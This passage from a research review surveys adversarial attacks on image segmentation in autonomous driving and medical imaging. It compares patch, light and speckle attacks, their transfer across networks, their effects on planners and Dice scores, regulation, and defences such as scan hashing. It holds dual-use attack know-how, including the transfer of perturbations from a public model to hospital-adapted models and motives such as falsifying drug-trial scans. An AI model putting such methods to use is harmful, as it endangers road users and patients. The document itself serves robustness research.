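| PIDNet-L | 90.4% | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5% | 70.6% | 64.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1% | 68.5% | 60.4% |

In the same test, the PIDNet-S patch from *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* was no more harmful to these networks than random colours. Not knowing the target network is therefore a smaller obstacle for an attacker than it seemed in 2022. But all of OmniPatch's results are digital, and Aggarwal and colleagues say physical experiments are still needed. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises a patch as a manhole cover to fool both segmentation and depth estimation, also in simulation.

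Striking images of damage far from a patch need careful interpretation. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* separates patches computed for a single frame from patches that must work on many, and treats the single-frame results as an upper bound, not an attack. The same caution applies to driving, because a printed billboard can't be changed for each frame.

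Printed patches have had stronger effects on simpler tasks. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a patch trained in simulation and then printed made a network segment a real blue cylinder as a cube, in scenes with only a few plain shapes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test from a moving car, with an A4 sheet on a pedestrian's chest. The object detector found the person reliably when the sheet was blank and failed completely when it showed the patch. A detector gives one answer per person, and this patch was on the person it had to hide, whereas a roadside poster used against a segmentation network has to change many labels on objects it doesn't touch.

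### How much the weak outdoor result proves

Nesti and colleagues conclude from their results that the practical relevance of these attacks is questionable, and the evidence supports this view fairly well. The effect shrank at each step towards real-world conditions, even though the attackers knew the network and could train on the streets they meant to attack. In the simulator, they also had billboards of nearly 30 square metres and knew the exact geometry. The remaining errors were mostly around the poster, and a car is close enough to be affected by them only briefly. Universal patches could barely hide pedestrians even in digital images.

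The other reading is that the tests show only how far these particular attacks reached. The outdoor poster was small to limit cost, and the supplement notes that larger billboards would be legal. The researchers did not test the pair of patches outdoors, or the scene-specific method, which had done better in the simulator. They printed a patch for ICNet, which had held up better on Cityscapes than BiSeNet and far better than PSPNet. The supplement describes the printed patches as a possible "actual threat", a different emphasis from the main paper's conclusion.

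Digital attacks give some reason for caution, since networks that looked fairly robust in 2018 scored zero once researchers improved the loss. But a better loss can't remove every limit on a physical attack, because a small poster 40 metres away will still be only a few dozen pixels wide. The evidence gives reasonable grounds to think that one modest poster won't ruin these real-time networks' label maps from a distance. It is much weaker for large billboards seen at close range, and for transformers, whose global attention can carry a patch's influence across the image. One printed patch on one network is also a very small sample.

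Weather and light may be the more common problem. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025) searched for damaging combinations of realistic image distortions and reduced a DeepLabV3 model's mIoU on Cityscapes to 6.4%. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 16 levels, and a search for the worst combination doesn't show how often a car would encounter it.

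### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

A self-driving car's software usually combines label maps from successive frames, so an error that appears only once may have no effect. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of a certain error, five in a row would happen only 0.03% of the time. But errors caused by a poster aren't independent, because the poster stays in view and its effect grows as the car approaches. Combining frames therefore protects much better against isolated errors than against a patch that works from many angles.

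Other sensors can contradict the camera. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, would still detect a pedestrian whom the camera network had labelled as road. It helps less with painted lane markings or with telling road from a level pavement. The effect of an error also depends on the planner, which chooses the car's path. Mislabelled sky may not change the path, but a strip of road mislabelled as pavement across the lane could make the car stop.

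None of these tests follows an attack from pixel labels to a manoeuvre. The nearest evidence concerns online map construction, in which a network turns the views from several cameras into lines for road edges, lane dividers and crossings. Early versions did this by segmentation, and newer ones predict the lines directly. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that these networks are biased towards predicting symmetrical roads. At a fork, a bright light or a printed patch at the roadside can make the network predict a straight edge where the road turns off.

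They fed the altered maps to a standard path planner for 100 recorded scenes with forks or similar layouts. An "unreachable goal" means that the planner found no path to at least one destination, and an "unsafe path" crosses the true edge of the road:

| Attack | Unreachable goal | Unsafe path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 10% |
| Light, random positions | 34% | 22% |
| Light, chosen position | 44% | 27% |
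| Patch, random positions | 33% | 11% |
| Patch, chosen position | 44% | 21% |

The figures for each goal come from attacks designed for that goal. Light at random positions already raised the rate of unsafe paths from 10% to 22%, so much of the harm from light needed little skill. Choosing the position added another 5 points, but with 100 scenes that difference could be chance.

The attack that caused the unsafe paths lowered the map's average precision only from 47.1% to 44.4% with light and 44.5% with patches. A small drop in an average score can therefore come with a large change in the car's planned path, and the same is probably true of mIoU. Adding lidar reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Against VAD, a network that plans the car's path itself, the attacks increased the average distance between the planned and actual paths from 0.77 to 3.71 metres.

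Lou and colleagues also produced the false straight edges on a test vehicle in five real scenes. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) later examined in *TwinIR* why a single light often fails. The network can recover the true shape of the road from another visible edge, so context also protects the car. Disturbing both edges with near-infrared light, which cameras register but people hardly see, raised the rate of unreachable goals from 41.7% to 53.0% and of unsafe paths from 26.0% to 31.7%, averaged over three networks. This attack also distorted the map on a real test vehicle. It is the strongest physical result on road layout from 2025 and 2026 described here, but it doesn't attack a segmentation network.

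Percentages from different studies are hard to compare, even when the measures share a name. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) counts a path as unsafe if the planner gives it a higher cost than the path planned from the clean map. A harmless detour could count as unsafe under that definition, but not under the one Lou and colleagues use.

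Another weakness of recorded scenes is that the car can't react and correct itself. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes tests in CARLA in which the simulated car perceives, plans and acts on every frame. The attack falsified lidar information shared between vehicles, so the tests don't measure the effect of posters, but they show how perception errors can affect driving. False obstacles caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads. In 4 of 10 runs with a real obstacle, the car was late in deciding to brake, which made a collision more likely. In the worst of these, it was still doing 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

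Attacks can also target the driving decision instead of the labels. *EMPERROR* (2024) generates plausible object-detection errors and searches for ones that make a planner collide, some of which caused unwarranted acceleration. In *Off the Rails* (2026), planners that work directly from sensor data had a collision rate of 31.65% when the attack ran for 5 optimisation steps and 60.76% when it ran for 50. The gradient of an older attack was almost at right angles to the direction that causes collisions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.02. An attack that does well on one measure may therefore do little to cause a crash, and a test based only on mIoU could miss perturbations that cause crashes.

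### What the rules require

Vehicle rules cover such attacks in general terms. UN Regulation No. 155, which governs the cybersecurity of new vehicle types in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it, requires manufacturers to assess the risks to a vehicle, address them and test their countermeasures. Its annex of threats doesn't name adversarial images. The closest entry is the manipulation of sensor data, with the example of a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which can include a printed patch.

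The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause model errors, and it mentions adversarial examples by name. But Article 2 exempts AI systems in products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Neither text specifies a patch size, a perturbation budget or a minimum score under attack.

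## Medical image segmentation

Medical software segments a scan mainly to measure something, such as the volume of a tumour or the outline of an organ that radiotherapy should spare. The network usually chooses between a few classes, often only "lesion" and "background", and the structure that matters may fill a tiny part of the image. Many scans are greyscale, so the attacker has one value per pixel to change instead of three. CT and MRI scanners produce volumes made of voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels. A block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, a common input size, needs 884,736 labels. Most medical segmentation networks descend from U-Net.

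### The Dice score and a small lesion

Medical researchers usually report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes:

Dice = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

For a single mask it follows directly from the IoU:

Dice = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67. The two scores rank masks of the same object in the same order, but Dice is higher for any imperfect mask that overlaps the object. The conversion doesn't hold exactly for averages over many images.

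A round lesion 12 pixels across in a 256 × 256 image covers about 113 pixels. If an attack removes a one-pixel rim from the predicted mask, 79 pixels remain. Only about 34 of the 65,536 labels have changed, so pixel accuracy is still 99.95%, but the measured area has fallen by 31%. In a three-dimensional scan, removing a one-voxel rim from a spherical lesion of the same diameter would reduce its measured volume by 42%.

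The Dice score for the shrunken mask is 0.82. If the attack added a rim instead, the score would be 0.85, and the measured area would be 36% too large. A Dice score therefore shows that an outline is wrong, but not whether the tumour now seems to be shrinking or growing, which a doctor would act on.

### Attacks as a test of brain segmentation

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, used adversarial attacks mainly to find out which of several equally accurate networks would cope with difficult inputs. They trained three networks on 27 MRI volumes of the brain, keeping a fifth of the patients for testing. They then attacked the networks with DAG, the 2017 method that works through the pixels still labelled correctly, using three kinds of target. One labelled every pixel as background, another gave a small share of pixels a random wrong class, and the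 mildest enlarged a single structure.

As a control, they added Rician noise, the kind typical of MRI, at a strength that left the images as similar to the originals as the attacked ones were. These are the average Dice scores:

| Network | Clean | Rician noise | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

U-Net and DenseNet performed equally well on clean scans but scored 21 points apart under attack, so their clean scores did not predict their robustness. Noise barely harmed DenseNet, but it did about two thirds as much damage to SegNet as the attacks did.

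DenseNet's 0.667 is an average over mild and severe targets that includes perturbations computed on the other two networks, so it isn't a worst case. The ranking is also based on about five brains, since a fifth of the 27 volumes were used for testing.

### Making the network draw a chosen mask

DAG tends to produce masks with shapes that no organ has, which would reveal the tampering. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, therefore took each target mask from another patient's image. They attacked two U-Nets, one that outlines the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one that outlines skin lesions.

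At each step, their attack raises the target class's output only at pixels that don't yet have their target label. As the mask approaches the target, fewer pixels contribute and progress would stall, so the attack multiplies its step by

α = β · IoU + τ

where the IoU measures the match with the target so far, and β and τ are small constants. Over 1,000 attacked images, the predicted mask overlapped the target with an average IoU of 97% for the eye images and 89% for the skin images. A simpler version that kept pushing every pixel reached only 47% and 43%, with larger perturbations. Its pixel accuracy on the eye images was nevertheless 94%, because most of the picture is background in both masks.

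Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible. The changes were small on average, but the largest change to any value was about 0.17 of the full range, or 43 levels. That is roughly five times the usual budget of 8. The results show that an attacker with the weights can impose a realistic outline, but they don't show that a budget of 8 is enough.

### Three-dimensional scans

In 2021 most tests of medical networks still used short PGD attacks. In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) adapted AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks on classifiers, to segmentation and applied it to the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a set of ten tasks with 2,633 CT and MRI volumes. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but for segmentation they counted an attack as successful when it pushed the Dice score below half of the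 task's clean average.

Two of AutoAttack's four members use APGD, which was much stronger than ordinary PGD with the same loss. The area under the curve of Dice against budget was 0.48 for PGD and 0.30 for APGD. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, also found damaging perturbations but took far more computation. The fourth member, FAB, found none, probably more because of FAB's limitations than because the networks were robust.

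Their defence, ROG, is a small network with 2.6 million weights, trained with "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass for both the attack and the weight update. In one liver scan, attacks of only five steps at ε = 8 made a tumour disappear completely from the output of nnU-Net, the winner of the original Decathlon, but barely changed ROG's mask. nnU-Net had no adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from ROG's design and how much from its training. Adversarial training helped most with large structures such as the liver, which is similar to the size bias in robust models for photographs. On clean test scans, ROG averaged a Dice score of 0.69, against 0.75 for nnU-Net, and on its worst task it scored 0.36 against 0.69.

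A broader comparison came from Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They attacked six 3D networks on four datasets, with 20 steps for the iterative attacks and ε = 8 for those that change voxels directly. VAFA, an attack designed for medical volumes, instead alters the strength of different spatial frequencies, under a separate limit. The table shows how many Dice points the six networks lost on average:

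| Dataset | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal CT) | 0.7 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| AbdomenCT-1K (abdominal CT) | 1.3 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 58.7 |
| ACDC (heart MRI) | 1.3 | 28.2 | 61.5 | 33.0 |
| Hecktor (head and neck tumours) | 2.3 | 26.8 | 38.9 | 26.7 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that transformers resist attacks best and that networks built on Mamba, a newer way of processing long sequences, are the most vulnerable. Their white-box averages support only the claim about transformers. SegResNet, a convolutional network, lost the most, at 47.0 points, and the two Mamba networks lost about as much as U-Net. On Hecktor, PGD lowered the scores of all six networks by 37 to 42 points.

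Transfer between networks depended on the kind of attack. On BTCV, PGD perturbations computed on U-Net lowered the other five networks' scores by only 1.3 points on average, while VAFA perturbations lowered them by 43.4. VAFA's low-frequency changes, which alter brightness broadly and gradually, caused the drop, so blurring the scan would probably not prevent it. On Hecktor, though, even VAFA lowered the other networks' scores by only 8.4 points.

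### Medical versions of Segment Anything

Developers have adapted SAM to medicine by training it further on scans. One version, MedSAM, was trained on 1,570,263 image-mask pairs, according to *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs*. Anyone can download the original SAM, so an attacker can use it to prepare an attack on a hospital's adapted version even if the hospital keeps that version secret.

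*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack on a version of SAM adapted to outline organs in abdominal CT scans. The attack uses only the public SAM, not the medical network's weights or training images. It pushes the features that the public encoder computes away from their normal values, in 10 steps at ε = 10. The basic form of the attack lowered the medical network's mean Dice score from 81.9% to 40.8%.

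The attacker's gradient is slightly wrong because further training has changed the encoder in ways the attacker doesn't know. Xia and colleagues imitate those changes by mixing randomly weighted features from earlier layers into the loss, so that the perturbation can't depend on the exact weights of one encoder. This alone lowered the score to 6.3%. Starting from a universal pattern computed on 20,000 ordinary images lowered it to 5.2%.

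Shared weights probably explain the contrast with the weak transfer of PGD on BTCV. Malik and colleagues' six networks were trained separately, whereas the medical SAM inherited its encoder from the public SAM. Its developers adapted it with LoRA, which keeps the two encoders close by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. Retraining every weight might weaken the transfer, but the test on CT scans didn't include a network retrained that way. Perturbations that Malik and colleagues made with pixel-based attacks on the six unrelated networks had little effect on SAM-Med3D, a version of SAM for 3D scans.

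*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that FGSM and PGD only marginally lowered the Dice score of CLIPSeg, a model that segments whatever a text prompt describes. Attacks that maximize the average pixel loss have overestimated robustness before, so a small drop under these two attacks is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Ultrasound and 500 queries

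Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, tested an attacker who sees only the predicted masks and has 500 queries for each of 31 test nodules. Ultrasound images naturally contain a lot of grainy noise called speckle, so their main attack adds more of it around the edge of the predicted nodule and searches for the version that harms the segmentation most.

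The attack lowered the U-Net's average Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, while pixel accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. The drop in Dice score ranged from 0.04 for one nodule to 0.78 for another. The perturbation was strong in places, changing pixel values by up to 0.27 of the full range. The experiment did not test equally strong speckle chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the search and how much from extra speckle near the border.

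Blurring and filtering the image brought the score back to 0.57. A second attack, which altered the image's frequencies, did less damage (a score of 0.65), but none of three defences significantly reduced that damage. Dietrich and McShannon computed both attacks on the undefended network. An attacker who knew about the filter would probably do better, as with JPEG compression on photographs.

### Who could alter a scan, and why

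The most developed account of why someone would attack a medical model comes from the United States, where insurers pay for individual procedures and billing fraud is already common. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which an insurer pays for mole removal only if a classifier labels the mole malignant, and a dermatologist alters the photographs to get paid.

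Attacks on segmentation models could distort the results of drug trials. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that many cancer trials measure tumour burden, the amount of tumour visible in a patient's scans. If a regulator required an algorithm to measure it, a company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment to make the tumours measure smaller. Some companies might have a more sympathetic motive, such as rescuing a borderline trial of a drug that might save lives. Insurers might want mild disease to go undetected, which is the opposite of the error doctors might want.

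In all these cases, the attacker handles the image before someone else's software analyses it. An attacker who could change the software's output directly would not need a perturbation. Substituting another patient's scan would also make a perturbation unnecessary, but a substitution is easier to detect because a perturbation preserves the features that identify the patient. X-rays and retinal images are nearly as individual as fingerprints, and software can compare them with earlier ones.

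Hospitals also lack some of the obstacles that protect cars from attack. Staff take scans in standard positions with standard exposure, so the attacker doesn't have to allow for changing distance and light. Many medical networks start from the same few public models, which should help attacks transfer between them, as the attack on the medical SAM later confirmed. Record systems have no shared way to check that a file is unaltered, and fixes arrive slowly. In 2013, for example, most American hospitals still used a disease coding scheme from 1978, although its replacement had appeared in 1990.

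The argument that adversarial attacks seriously threaten medical image segmentation still rests mostly on the incentives people have to carry them out. Finlayson and colleagues' experiments attacked classifiers rather than segmentation models, and in 2019 they wrote that nobody had yet found an adversarial attack in health care.

### What a doctor would notice

A doctor who sees the outline drawn over the scan has a good chance of spotting a large error. The attacked scan still looks normal, so an optic disc outline taken from another patient would visibly miss the disc. Realistic but wrong outlines would be much more dangerous where the software reports only a number, or where nobody looks at most of the images.

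Small errors are harder to spot. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) notes that radiologists disagree about where a tumour ends, particularly about the boundaries between the tumour, the swelling around it and dead tissue. An outline that is one pixel too tight all the way round could therefore pass as an expert's opinion, even though it removes 31% of the lesion's area in the earlier example. An attacker could also restrict the changes to borderline cases, where a second expert couldn't prove the result wrong. If an attack removes a small lesion from the segmentation, there is no outline to check, and the doctor has to find the lesion unaided.

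Software might draw attention to the doubtful parts of a segmentation. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial search to identify fragile pixels and mark them as uncertain. The method is meant to measure uncertainty, not to detect tampering. For classifiers, *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Ma, Niu and colleagues found medical images easier to attack than ordinary photographs, but the attacks easier to detect. They attribute this to perturbations that fall outside the part of the image that matters.

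### Scanners, movement and noise

Many researchers think ordinary faults deserve more attention than attackers. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (2019) criticised most attack studies for assuming unrealistic attackers, and generated plausible changes in anatomy and appearance instead. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* cites a study by Mårtensson and colleagues in which a network's performance on MRI fell sharply when the scanners and protocols differed from those in its training data. Newer work on medical SAMs often tests this kind of problem. *RobustMedSAM* (2026), for example, uses 12 types of image degradation on 35 datasets.

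Simulated faults usually have a modest measured effect. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 19 kinds of fault, including movement, noise and reflected light, to MedSAM and to SAM-Med2D, another medical SAM. The average loss of IoU ranged from 0.025 for networks with every weight retrained to 0.048 for those adapted with LoRA. The loss was smallest for brain MRI (0.019) and largest for endoscopy (0.050). These averages include mild faults, and simulated faults may not capture everything that changes with a new scanner.

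A white-box attack on a single scan usually does far more harm than noise. PGD lowered the Dice scores of Malik and colleagues' networks by 17 to 61 times as many points as Gaussian noise did. The exception is SegNet in Paschali and colleagues' test, where noise alone did much of the harm.

Whether attacks or ordinary faults cause more harm overall depends on how often each occurs. Suppose ordinary faults lower the Dice score by 0.04 in one scan out of ten. An attack that lowers it by 0.4 would have to reach one scan in a hundred to do as much damage on average. As of 2019 there were no known attacks in hospitals, while faulty images occurred daily, so the sceptics are probably right about the typical patient. The average is a weaker guide to the risk in a drug trial, where someone with a motive could choose exactly which scans to alter.

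### Proposals for regulators

Finlayson and colleagues considered whether regulators should keep vulnerable algorithms out of use until developers make them resilient. They thought this might do more harm than good, because the algorithms could improve care for millions of people and a reliable defence was not close. Rules written too early could also guard against the wrong threats.

One proposed defense starts with record-keeping. A scanner would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture and store it securely. If even one voxel were altered before the file reached the algorithm, its hash would no longer match the stored one. In the United States, regulators could add this practice to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which already set standards for hospital laboratories.

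A fingerprint computed when the machine records a scan would expose most of the attacks described here, however good the perturbation, because they alter the scan afterwards. It wouldn't stop someone who interferes earlier. The 2018 paper describes an eye doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera's lens, and the camera would compute its fingerprint from an image that already contains the patch.
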